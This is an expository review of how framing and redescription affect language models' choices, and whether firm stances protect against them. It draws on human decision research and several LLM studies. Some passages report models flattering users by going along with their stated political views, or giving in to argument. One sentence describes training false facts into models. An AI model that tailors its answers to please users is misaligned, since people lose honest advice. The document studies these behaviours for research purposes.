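# Whether a language model's stance on an issue protects it from framing effects

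## Framing, unpacking and the rule that description should not matter

Framing is the choice of words used to present a decision. A surgeon can describe the same operation by telling a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive it or that 10 of every 100 die. When such a change in wording changes what people choose, psychologists call it a framing effect. Researchers now look for the same effect in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

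Studies of language models find framing effects, but unevenly across models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, worded as lives saved or as lives lost. Two of the models' choices still differed by 28 to 66 percentage points between the wordings even when the models could read extra information first. The same paper cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) were largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

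One idea is that the effect of framing depends on how firmly a model already holds a position. A model with a firm position on an issue should keep to it however someone describes the choice, and a model with a weak position should drift with the wording. The idea comes from ordinary experience of people. Calling a steak tender on the menu doesn't persuade a lifelong vegetarian to order it, but it might persuade a diner who hasn't decided what to eat. If the idea holds for language models too, a tester could learn something about how robust a model's values are by redescribing choices and seeing whether its answers change. That inference needs a clear account of what counts as mere redescription, which is harder to give than it looks.

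### The disease problem

The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that an unusual disease threatened to kill 600 people in the United States, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as lives lost.

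| Wording | Certain programme | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | one-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | "400 people will die" | 22% | one-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups seem to have had the same two programmes to choose from. Support for the certain one still fell by 50 points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. The original gap is fairly large. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a difference of 22 points.

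Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording sets, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger gives a later version of the formula, in which a gain of x has the value x to the power 0.88 and a loss of x has that value multiplied by −2.25. With this formula and the probabilities taken at face value, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain programme has the higher value. Losing 400 for certain comes to about −439 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to about −418, so the gamble has the higher value.

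This pattern appears to break description invariance, the rule that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Tversky and Kahneman, who state the rule this way in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), regard it as so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. In a medical example from the same paper, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when they read survival figures, and 44% did when they read the same figures as deaths. Experienced physicians shifted as much as patients did.

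One good reason to obey the rule is that breaking it can leave a chooser worse off by any standard. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, the popular picks give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular picks give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so the gain is larger and the loss is smaller. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations, already added up, to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

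Some developers may want language models to respond to language as people do, even when that means breaking the rule. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, rewrote 1,000 real texts in a more positive or more negative light and found that all eleven models they tested responded in a human-like way. They leave open whether developers should correct this behaviour or preserve it. The bets above are a fairly strong reason to correct it in models that give advice about medicine or money.

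### Four ways to redescribe a choice

A tester can also redescribe a choice without touching the words for any outcome, by changing how finely the list of alternatives divides them. This is unpacking. Suppose a family is planning its Saturday. One parent asks whether to go to the beach or do something in town. The other asks whether to go to the beach, the museum, the cinema or the market. Everyone in the family knows that the town has those three attractions and no others, so the two questions offer exactly the same days out. By the rule of invariance, the votes for museum, cinema and market should add up to the votes that "something in town" would have got. They may well not. A child who does not care and points at random lands on the town half the time with the short list and three-quarters of the time with the long one. (Judgements of probability have a similar weakness, which is the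 subject of Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994).)

Rewording and unpacking leave the decision alone. Much of what goes under the name of framing does more than that, and it helps to line the manipulations up by how much they change. The table below does so for one invented question: *A town of 1,000 households has one grant to spend. It can build a flood wall that will protect exactly 900 households, or renovate one public building, either the library or the pool. Last winter a flood drove a family of five from their home. Which should the town choose?*

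| Manipulation | What the tester does | The question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewording | Replaces a description with one that is logically the same | The wall "will leave exactly 100 households unprotected" |
| Unpacking | Lists the parts of an alternative separately | "It can build the flood wall, renovate the library, or renovate the pool" |
| Emphasis change | Keeps the facts and makes some of them more prominent | The question opens with the family of five, dwells on the night they lost their home, and mentions the library and pool in passing |
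| Directed cue | Adds a sentence or example that pushes towards one alternative | "Personally, I hope they build the wall" |

Only equivalent rewording and unpacking strictly test invariance. A model violates it by recommending the wall when the wall "protects 900" but the library when the wall "leaves 100 unprotected", because the two descriptions state the same facts. A model also violates it if support for the wall drops when the library and the pool are listed on separate lines, provided the tester counts votes for the two buildings together.

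A directed cue can give a model a reason to change its answer. The user's hope is a new fact, and an assistant meant to help that user may reasonably give it some weight, at least on a matter of taste. A changed answer therefore shows that the model defers or is open to persuasion, but calling it inconsistent would take a further argument. An unchanged answer is easier to interpret because it shows that the model resisted the cue, whether or not it was obliged to.

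It is less clear whether a change of emphasis should change the answer. The facts stay the same, but a person who tells the story of the flooded family first, and at length, is suggesting that the family is what matters, and a listener who had given floods little thought may see the point. Kühberger discusses a stronger claim by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, that it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even for someone who knows that they describe the same act, because each brings out different reasons. In Bermúdez's example, Agamemnon is deciding whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia, which he can see as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. Kühberger is not convinced that this carries over to pairs like "70% success" and "30% failure", and it is hard to see what reason the second phrase could bring out that the first does not.

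The distinction matters because most framing research uses the looser kind of frame. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) reports from a review of political communication experiments that about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames and only one in ten were logically equivalent. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), research on language models tends to conflate framing with persuasion or with changes of fact. A headline figure for "framing sensitivity" can therefore mix failures of consistency with sensible responses to new information.

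### When "200 will be saved" means "at least 200"

Even the disease problem may not belong in the strict category. The argument that its two versions are equivalent relies on subtracting 200 from 600 to get 400. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, points out that this works only if readers take the numbers as exact. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that many. Someone who says "I have twenty pounds on me" may have twenty-three. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, then the first programme saves 200 or more and the second saves 200 or fewer. It is then quite sensible to prefer the first programme to the gamble and the gamble to the second.

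Mandel asked people how they read the numbers in a very similar problem, and 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among the people who answered "at least". When he completed the descriptions, so that the certain option mentioned both the 200 and the 400, the share who read the number as "at least" fell to 24% and the wording no longer affected people's choices.

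Later evidence makes that less decisive than it looks. Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, relays a worry from Chick and colleagues that people may pick whichever reading makes the choice they have just made look reasonable. A more direct test is to write "exactly 200". When Mandel did this with about 38 people per condition, the gap shrank from 32 points to 16. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, note that this reduction was not statistically significant. They repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in place.

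The newest and most thorough test is DeKay (2026), *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, which gave 1,697 American adults four scenarios each. With the standard, incomplete wording, 23.8% took the gamble in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. With both options fully described, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions therefore cut the gap by more than half, to about ten points. The "at least" reading may not explain all of the reduction, because a complete description also puts good news and bad news side by side in both versions. Mandel seems to be right that the classic wording overstates how inconsistent people are, but his finding that complete descriptions leave no framing effect was either wrong or the result of unlucky samples.

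Even when a number is qualified by "exactly", a speaker's choice of wording can itself be evidence, as Sher and McKenzie observe in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Suppose that doctors who trust a treatment quote its survival rate 70% of the time and its death rate otherwise, while doctors who doubt it quote the survival rate only 40% of the time. A patient who initially has no idea what the doctor thinks should put the chance that the doctor trusts the treatment at 64% after hearing the survival rate, or 33% after hearing the death rate. The two sentences are logically equivalent but support different conclusions. Sher and McKenzie therefore want to count two descriptions as the same only if a listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. They find good evidence that wording conveys extra information when it describes a single percentage ("75% lean" beef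 against "25% fat"), but are more tentative about gambles like the disease problem. Language models learn from text written by people with these habits, so they may well have picked up the same associations.

None of this invalidates the strict test, because the rule as Tversky and Kahneman worded it applies only to two descriptions that the chooser would, on reflection, recognise as the same problem. For a tester, this means writing "exactly", stating both halves of every outcome, and making clear that the wording comes from a fixed form and not from someone with an opinion.

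### Putting the question to a language model

A model can develop leanings on an issue even if nobody deliberately put them there. It first learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of human writing, and tendencies in that writing can carry over into its predictions. Developers then train the model further on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes both routes and notes that learning from text alone can embed decision patterns, even without explicit reward. The model ends up with a disposition, meaning that when it is given a question about flood walls and libraries, it is more likely to produce one answer than the other.

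A model's training text also includes the psychology literature, which can spoil the classic problems as tests. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 155 times per condition. When the prompt did not name the framing effect, the model chose the certain option nearly every time under both wordings. When the prompt named it, the model chose that option 99.4% of the time in the gain version and 37.5% in the loss version. Testing only with the effect named, or only without, would therefore have given a misleading picture of the model. Recall of the textbook percentages cannot fully explain the gap between the gain and loss versions, because the gap was even wider on invented scenarios unrelated to medicine.

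"More likely" is meant literally here. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random in proportion. This is sampling, and because of it the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. It also gives the percentages a different meaning from the ones in the disease problem. There, 72% was a share of people, each of whom answered once and saw one wording. For a model it is a share of repeated answers from a single chooser, which can meet both wordings in separate conversations with no memory of the other. (DeKay warns that differences between groups of people need not hold for any individual. With a model one can check.)

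A single answer to each wording is therefore very weak evidence of a framing effect. If a model recommends the flood wall 70% of the time under both wordings, there is no framing effect, but with 20 answers per wording the two measured percentages will still differ by around 12 points on average by chance. With 400 answers per wording, the average difference falls to under 3 points. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a test of seven models on gain and loss wordings, recommends that evaluations account for variation across repeated calls as well as variation between equivalent descriptions. Setting the software to give only the most probable answer does not solve the problem, because a model that would recommend the wall 51% of the time then gives the same answer as one that would recommend it 99% of the time.

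Once there are enough answers to estimate a probability, converting it into log-odds is often convenient. The odds are the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If a model picks the wall 80% of the time, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the log-odds are about 1.39. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper limit. They are zero when the model is equally likely to choose either alternative and negative when it is more likely to choose the other one.

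## Whether firm attitudes protect people from question wording

Pollsters believed that firm views protect people from the effects of question wording. The survey researcher Stanley Payne wrote in 1951 that even with a loaded question, "if people feel strongly their replies should come out about the same". In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) quote him and several others who made the same claim. They could find only three studies that had tested it, and the results did not agree.

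It is plausible that firm attitudes protect people from question wording. People with strong attitudes usually hold more extreme ones, so a small change in how harsh an answer sounds is unlikely to make them switch sides. They also don't need hints from the question to know what they think, and they are harder to persuade if the question contains an argument.

### Twenty-seven survey experiments

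Krosnick and Schuman analyzed 27 experiments that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center ran in telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. Interviewers asked a random half of the respondents one version of a question and the other half a different version, then asked everyone how strong their attitude on the issue was. Some surveys asked about intensity (how strong the person's feelings were), some about importance (how much the issue counted in the person's vote in congressional elections) and some about certainty (how sure the person was, or how easily the view might change).

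If Payne was right, changing the question should have moved people with weak attitudes more than people with strong ones. The last column of the table gives the average difference between the two groups in percentage points, and a positive number supports Payne.

| Change to the question | Example | Experiments | Extra shift among people with weaker attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | "Our oil will run out in 15 years" comes before or after "there will be plenty in 25 years" | 4 | 2.8 |
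| Order of the questions | A question about abortion for a married woman who wants no more children comes before or after one about a serious defect in the baby | 5 | 2.8 |
| Tone | Should the country "allow", or "forbid", speeches against democracy? | 2 | −10.0 |
| Counterargument | A question about gun permits does or does not mention the rights of gun owners | 9 | −2.8 |
| Agree or choose | People agree or disagree that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, or they choose between the two | 4 | −5.4 |
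| Middle answer | A question about stricter or less strict marijuana penalties does or does not offer "about the same" | 3 | 17.2 |

Across all 27 experiments, the average difference was effectively zero, at −0.4 points, with a margin of error of about three points either way (calculated from the published test statistic). Some experiments used two measures of attitude strength, so there were 31 comparisons. Fifteen went the way Payne expected and 16 went the other way. Intensity, importance and certainty were about equally poor predictors of resistance to question wording.

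One of the abortion experiments could easily have led a researcher to conclude that firm attitudes protect people. In August 1979, changing the order of the questions shifted answers by 28.1 points among people who found the issue difficult but by only 10.1 points among people who were very certain. The Center repeated the experiment three times. The shifts were 17.8 points for the uncertain and 15.1 for the certain in the first repeat, 12.1 and 7.6 in the second, and 22.0 and 25.0 in the third. Krosnick and Schuman attributed the August 1979 result to chance.

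The clear exception is offering a middle answer. In a 1976 survey question on marijuana penalties, offering "about the same" raised the share who gave that answer by 23.2 points among people without strong feelings on the issue and by 9.5 points among people with strong feelings. Krosnick and Schuman regard this as a special case, because people with strong attitudes tend to be at one end or the other and have little reason to choose the middle. The longer question also does more than reword the shorter one, since it offers an answer that people would otherwise have had to volunteer.

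The change of tone is the closest of the six to an equivalent rewording, since refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it. Only two experiments tested it, and they disagreed. In one, the shift was 17.0 points among people who were certain of their view and 18.9 among people who were not. In the other, which measured intensity, people with strong feelings shifted by 21.7 points and the rest did not shift at all. A separate study by Hippler and Schwarz, which Krosnick and Schuman discuss, asked about salting icy streets and found that the gap between "forbid" and "allow" came mainly from people who were indifferent to the issue.

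A possible objection to the whole design is that the question about strength came last, so the wording of the main question could have affected how strongly people said they felt. Krosnick and Schuman checked for this and found that reported strength differed between versions in only 4 of 32 comparisons. The Center had also interviewed some people twice, a few months apart, using a different version each time. Adding a counterargument to a question about compulsory union membership moved people with strong feelings by 8.5 points and the others by 7.6.

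On the oil question, whether certainty seems to protect people depends on the scale used. People were more likely to give whichever answer they heard last. Among those who felt very certain, 7.8% expected the oil to run out when they heard that answer first and 16.7% when they heard it last. Among the less certain, the share rose from 28.7% to 47.0%. The less certain therefore moved about twice as far in percentage points, but the two groups moved about equally in log-odds, because the odds of giving that answer rose by a factor of 2.4 among the very certain and 2.2 among the less certain. Krosnick and Schuman used a logarithmic scale in their significance tests for this reason, and on that scale certainty made no difference. Their average over all 27 experiments is in percentage points, which should have favoured Payne's view wherever the firmer group's answers were also more lopsided, but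 the average was still zero.

### Better measures of strength

This question is hard to answer partly because attitude "strength" covers many things. Psychologists have measured how much people know about an issue, how much they have thought about it, how important it is to them, how certain and how extreme their view is, how quickly it comes to mind, how much emotion goes with it, and whether it mixes liking with disliking. Krosnick and Schuman note that several of these properties correlate only weakly with each other. A person can feel strongly about abortion and still find it a hard question, so whether they count as firm depends on which property the interviewer asks about.

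Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, used a fuller measure, asking participants several questions about the strength of their attitudes. Three weeks later, the participants took part in an experiment on context effects, the shifts that earlier questions in a survey cause in the answers to later ones. On one of the two issues, the effect was significantly larger among people with weak attitudes. A second experiment gave a similar result with a different measure, how closely an attitude was linked to the person's other attitudes. In a third, attitude strength made a difference when the researchers measured it with many items covering several of its aspects, but not when they used a single item.

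That could explain why the Michigan surveys, which relied on single follow-up questions, found so little. A poor measure puts some people in the wrong group, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose people with weak attitudes shift 10 points more than people with firm ones, and the follow-up question misplaces a quarter of each group. If the groups are the same size, the measured difference will be only 5 points. The average over the 27 experiments is compatible with a measured difference of up to about 3 points, so with this much misplacement a true difference of nearly 6 points could have gone unnoticed.

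Krosnick and Schuman considered whether measurement noise could explain their results and were not persuaded. They argue that a noisy measure should still produce a weak trend in the expected direction, but their results went in both directions. Similar questions had also worked well elsewhere, for example in predicting who would resist persuasion and whose views would stay the same over time.

*Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?* (Bassili and Krosnick, 2000) makes the explanation look weaker still. It examined extremity, response latency (how long a person takes to answer, a sign of how easily the view comes to mind), and overall indices that combined several measures. Different properties mattered for different wording effects, and none mattered consistently. The combined indices were not reliable predictors either, although combining measures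 should have helped if noise had been the only problem.

Bassili and Krosnick conclude that different wording effects come from different mental processes, which is probably the main reason the studies disagree. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divide answering into four stages, in which people interpret the question, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgement and choose a response. A firm attitude should help most with recall. Someone who has thought about abortion for years already has the main considerations in mind, and an earlier question about birth defects adds little. This may be why Lavine and colleagues, who studied only context effects, found some evidence that firm attitudes protect people. But a firm attitude does not much help someone who misunderstands the question. Holbrook, Krosnick and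 colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys and found that the order of the answers mattered most when the question was hard to follow, especially for people with the least education.

Chance can also affect the results, because a test of Payne's belief compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. In the first oil survey, which had 731 respondents, the less certain group shifted 9.4 points more than the certain group, but the margin of error was about 13 points either way. Experiments of this size will miss many real effects and occasionally find one that isn't there. Lavine and colleagues' result on one issue out of two could reflect either chance or a real effect that the other test missed.

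### Spreading choices over whatever groups are listed

The closest human evidence on unpacking, which the surveys so far did not test, comes from Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. They studied partition dependence, the tendency to spread choices or money over whatever groups a list happens to present. In one study, students divided a university's financial-aid budget among applicants from different income brackets. Half of the students saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for everything above. The other half saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above. Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*, report that the first group gave 96% of the budget to the poorer families and the second gave them 48%, although the students were told that the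 brackets were arbitrary.

In Study 5 by Fox and colleagues, people chose wines from a menu grouped by either country or grape. They spread their choices across the menu's groups, but those with more experience of wine did so less. In Study 6, the effect of grouping was weaker among people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. This result is the most direct support in this literature for the idea that firm preferences protect people from being swayed by how options are described.

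Later work casts doubt on Study 5. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated Studies 1, 2 and 5 with 607 Americans recruited online. The grouping of the options affected choices in all three, but experience with wine made no detectable difference (p = 0.84). A referee in *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), Peer Community In's published review of the replication plan, doubted that the number of bottles people had drunk was a good measure of expertise. He also objected that the original analysis left out everyone who had picked equal numbers of countries and grapes. Li did not repeat Study 6, but its result does not depend on Study 5, because a person can know a lot about wine without strongly preferring any particular bottle.

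Another of the original studies failed to replicate. Fox and colleagues had let people take five sweets from three bowls, two with one kind each and the third with two kinds. People who spread their choices evenly over the four kinds will take an average of 2.5 sweets from the two single-kind bowls combined, and people who spread them evenly over the bowls will take 3.3. The original participants fell in between. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (*Partition dependence in consumer choice*, 2017) ran the task three times with 219 adults in total and got averages of 2.50, 2.59 and 2.49, so the bowls made no difference. They suggest that their participants may have had stronger preferences than the original ones, but admit they have no particular reason to think so, and the original result could have been a fluke.

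Reichelson and colleagues also tested 80 children, who at first seemed to show the effect, with an average of 2.70. This turned out to be due to five children who had each taken five sweets of their favourite kind, which in every case was in a single-kind bowl. Strong preferences can therefore look like an effect of grouping if the favourites happen to be in single-kind bowls.

The financial-aid study did replicate. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, by Xing, Williams and colleagues, reports a replication at Wesleyan University. In 2013 the university had started considering applicants' ability to pay when deciding whom to admit, which led to demonstrations on campus. The researchers expected people there to have strong views about aid and thought the brackets might affect them less. But the 121 participants gave the poorer families 94.7% of the budget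 with one set of brackets and 49.4% with the other, a gap nearly as large as the original. The effect was still clear in a second experiment, in which participants saw both sets of brackets and the last digit of their student number determined which one they filled in.

Xing and colleagues inferred the strong views from recent campus events rather than measuring them, so conviction may have reduced the effect slightly, but it did not remove it. One likely reason is that people can believe strongly in helping poorer students without knowing what percentage to write next to each bracket.

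A rule that settles the question may protect people better than a firm attitude does. Williams and colleagues asked 80 adults to help a puppet share 12 food tokens fairly among four kinds of zoo animal. Two of the three boxes for the tokens were for one kind of animal each, and the third was for two kinds. Equal shares would put a total of 6 tokens in the two single-animal boxes, and the adults put in 6.16 on average, which is not significantly different. They presumably did not have strong feelings about feeding the animals, but they had a clear idea of what was fair. Young children, who may be less able to work out what a rule requires, are affected by how the boxes group the animals in this task.

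### Predictions for language models

Judging by the evidence from people, a firm stance is unlikely to protect a language model from redescription in general. Whether it helps will probably depend on the kind of redescription, so testers should report results separately for rewording, unpacking, changes of emphasis and directed cues. Adding "no preference" to the list of answers will probably attract a model less on issues where its stance is firm, just as people with strong feelings were less likely to choose the middle answer. Earlier questions in the same conversation should also influence it less on those issues, though the human evidence for this is patchy. If Study 6 is right, unpacking should have less effect as well. A model with an exact rule, such as "protect as many households as possible", may resist redescription better than one with only a strong general concern about floods.

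Lavine and colleagues measured attitude strength with many items, well before the experiment on context, and testers of models could do the same. Testers should also compare log-odds as well as percentages, because of what happened with the oil question. Repeated answers make the estimate for each issue more precise, but a comparison of five issues on which a model is firm with five on which it is not is still a small study.

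Other parts of the human research are harder to apply to language models. Psychologists can ask everyone the same question and compare people who feel strongly about the issue with people who don't. A tester who has only one model must compare different issues, and the model may be firm on, say, the simpler or more familiar ones. Simplicity or familiarity could then explain any difference in framing effects. Testing several models on the same issue avoids this problem, but models differ in many ways besides firmness. A model's report of its own certainty also may not mean what a person's would, so the pollsters' follow-up questions may not be usable.

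Partition dependence may also work differently in language models. Someone who picks five sweets at once may want variety, and someone who divides a budget may want to give every group a share. A model that recommends either the flood wall or the library, in a separate conversation each time, has no earlier picks to balance, so a wish for variety would not explain any partition dependence it showed. It could still respond to how the list divides the alternatives, as doctors do when they choose a single treatment from a menu.

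## What it means for a model to hold a position firmly

The pollsters' follow-up questions may not work on a language model, so a tester has to decide what else would count as firmness. There are at least five possibilities, shown here for a model that recommends the flood wall.

| Meaning of "firm" | What the tester measures | What a firm model does |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rating | How close the answer is to the end of a scale | Agrees "strongly" that the town should build the wall |
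| Repeatable answer | How often the model gives the same answer to the same question in separate conversations | Recommends the wall 100 times out of 100 |
| Resistance to argument | Whether the answer changes after the model reads a case for the other side | Still recommends the wall after reading a good case for the library |
| Resistance to retraining | Whether the answer changes after further training on examples that favour the other side | Still recommends the wall after training on answers that prefer public buildings |
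| Matching action | Whether the model's choices in a task agree with its answer | Puts the wall first when it drafts the town's budget |

A model can be firm in one of these ways and not in another. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) questioned ten models on 20 controversial or personal topics, asking each question five times. They scored the answers from −1 (strongly for one side) to 1 (strongly for the other), counting refusals as 0. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B was the least firm of the ten by strength of opinion, since its answers were on average only 0.36 from 0, but the second firmest by repeatability.

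Even a model that is firm in both of these ways may not have a clear position on the wider topic. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the most extreme answers in the study (0.79 from the midpoint) and the most repeatable, but it was the least consistent across different questions on the same topic, with an average standard deviation of 0.64. If its answers on each topic had all fallen on one side of the midpoint, this figure could not have been much above 0.5, so the model must have taken both sides on at least some topics. This isn't always a fault, since someone can support surrogacy and also think that a surrogate should be allowed to keep the child. But it may be wrong to describe a model as "firm on surrogacy" even if it is firm on each of 20 questions about surrogacy.

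### Why strength needs a measure of its own

To test whether firm stances resist framing, a tester has to define "firm" as something other than "resists framing". Suppose a tester asks about a flood wall in ten equivalent wordings and calls a model firm if its answer never changes. The finding that firm models show no framing effects would then be true by definition. Measuring firmness with five of the wordings and using the other five to test for framing effects would help a little, because it would show whether models unaffected by some rewordings are also unaffected by others, but it would not show that a strong view is the reason.

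Any of the five measures in the table avoids this problem, as long as the tester keeps the question's wording fixed during the measurement. Resistance to argument needs some care, because an argument is a kind of directed cue. A model that ignores arguments for the library will probably also ignore a user who says she likes libraries, so we wouldn't learn much from that correlation. It would be more interesting if resistance to argument predicted what happens when the tester lists the library and the pool separately.

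Researchers can also look for a stance inside the model by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it processes text. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) used probes on three models with publicly available weights, including Ministral 14B. When it gives advice on public policy, Ministral 14B goes along with almost any political view the user expresses. A probe could still predict which side the model picks when it has to choose for itself, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%. Probes may also help to distinguish a deep commitment from a trained-in answer. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained false facts into models, and probes could still distinguish most of these from true statements, though not the most plausible ones.

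Probes are not yet an established measure of how firmly a model holds a position. Pradhan and colleagues used theirs to find which side a model was on, not how strongly it leaned. They also caution that the probe may partly pick up the model's general manner as an assistant. Outside researchers also can't probe a model whose weights are private.

### Twelve models under argument

*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) is the most direct attempt to sort stances into firm and weak ones. It uses 19 statements about economics from the Political Compass, an online quiz. Ten are left-wing, such as "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold", and nine are right-wing, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Twelve models gave a short opinion on each statement, and a separate program classified each opinion as agreement or disagreement.

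Kabir and colleagues then gave the models each statement in two altered forms. One rephrased the statement and added a supporting argument, and the other negated it and added an argument for the negation. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. Kabir and colleagues called the original stance stable if it stayed the same and unstable if it reversed. Combining stability with the direction of the original stance gives four classes.

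| | Stable left | Unstable left | Stable right | Unstable right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning models | 37.5% | 34.9% | 10.5% | 17.1% |
| Right-leaning models | 13.2% | 21.1% | 44.7% | 21.1% |

About half of all stances were unstable. A model's overall political leaning was also a poor predictor of its stance on individual issues. Left-leaning models took the right-wing side on 27.6% of topics, and right-leaning models took the left-wing side on 34.3%.

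Kabir and colleagues suspected that the models were uncertain about their unstable stances. To check, they asked each question 20 times and calculated the semantic entropy of the answers, a measure of how much their meaning varies. They grouped answers that meant the same thing, regardless of wording, and summed −p × ln(p) over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. Twenty answers that all disagree with the statement have an entropy of 0, and an even split between agreeing and disagreeing gives about 0.69.

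Semantic entropy predicted instability, but not very well. The usual measure is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unstable topic has higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The headline figure of 0.78 is for the best model, Llama 2 70B. The other nine models with published scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the average of all ten is about 0.65. With only 19 topics per model, any one of these scores could easily be off by 0.2. Repeatable answers and resistance to argument therefore seem somewhat related in these models, but a tester could not safely use one as a substitute for the other.

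Kabir and colleagues also found that stances that resist argument are more likely to resist retraining. They gave three left-leaning Llama models a little further training (fine-tuning) on about 2,000 examples in which the preferred answer was right-wing. Unstable left-wing stances became stable right-wing ones 57.8% of the time. Stable left-wing stances did so significantly less often, though the paper gives no figure for them. Even so, on six of the 19 topics, Llama 2 7B went from a stable stance on one side before the training to a stable stance on the other side afterwards.

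Prompting gave a similar result. When Kabir and colleagues told models to answer as a person with strong left-wing or right-wing beliefs, stable stances rarely appeared on both sides of the same topic. They appeared on only one side for 58% to 95% of topics, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning result because the researchers judged the outcome by rerunning the same argument test, so some of the agreement comes from the method itself.

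PReSS has a drawback as a predictor of framing effects, because its opposing prompt both negates the statement and argues against it. A model that tends to agree with whatever sentence it reads would agree that the rich are too highly taxed and then agree that they are not. PReSS would label that stance unstable even if the argument had no effect. The stability label therefore partly measures sensitivity to wording, which brings back some of the circularity. A version that changed only the argument would avoid this.

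The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023. Newer models may behave quite differently. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, the less capable models gave in to unanimous opposition 91.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the more capable ones.

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. A simulated user either asked for the model's opinion, with growing insistence, or argued for one side over five turns without asking. A model counted as holding a position if it took the same side whatever the user believed (one neutral answer or refusal out of three was allowed). When asked, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4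 each held positions on 39.5% of topics. When the user argued instead, GPT-5.4 held positions on 21.1% and Sabiá-4 on only 7.9%.

The classification of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed on 17 of the 38 topics, although Nogueira and colleagues describe the model as relatively stable. It lost some positions under argument and gained about as many others. It therefore held positions on 55.3% of topics both times, which makes it look steadier than it was.

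### What one argument can do

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) took human-written arguments from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, which covers 107 disputed questions, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Five models had to choose a side on every question, and four more did so on the ten questions that most sharply divided the first five. Each model answered each question 15 times in each of six neutral wordings. When no arguments were provided, models chose the same side in at least 95% of their answers for 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue.

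A single dissenting argument could reverse even near-unanimous answers. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it opposed the law every time. When it read three arguments against and one in favour, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single dissenting argument shifted their answers by more than 50 percentage points.

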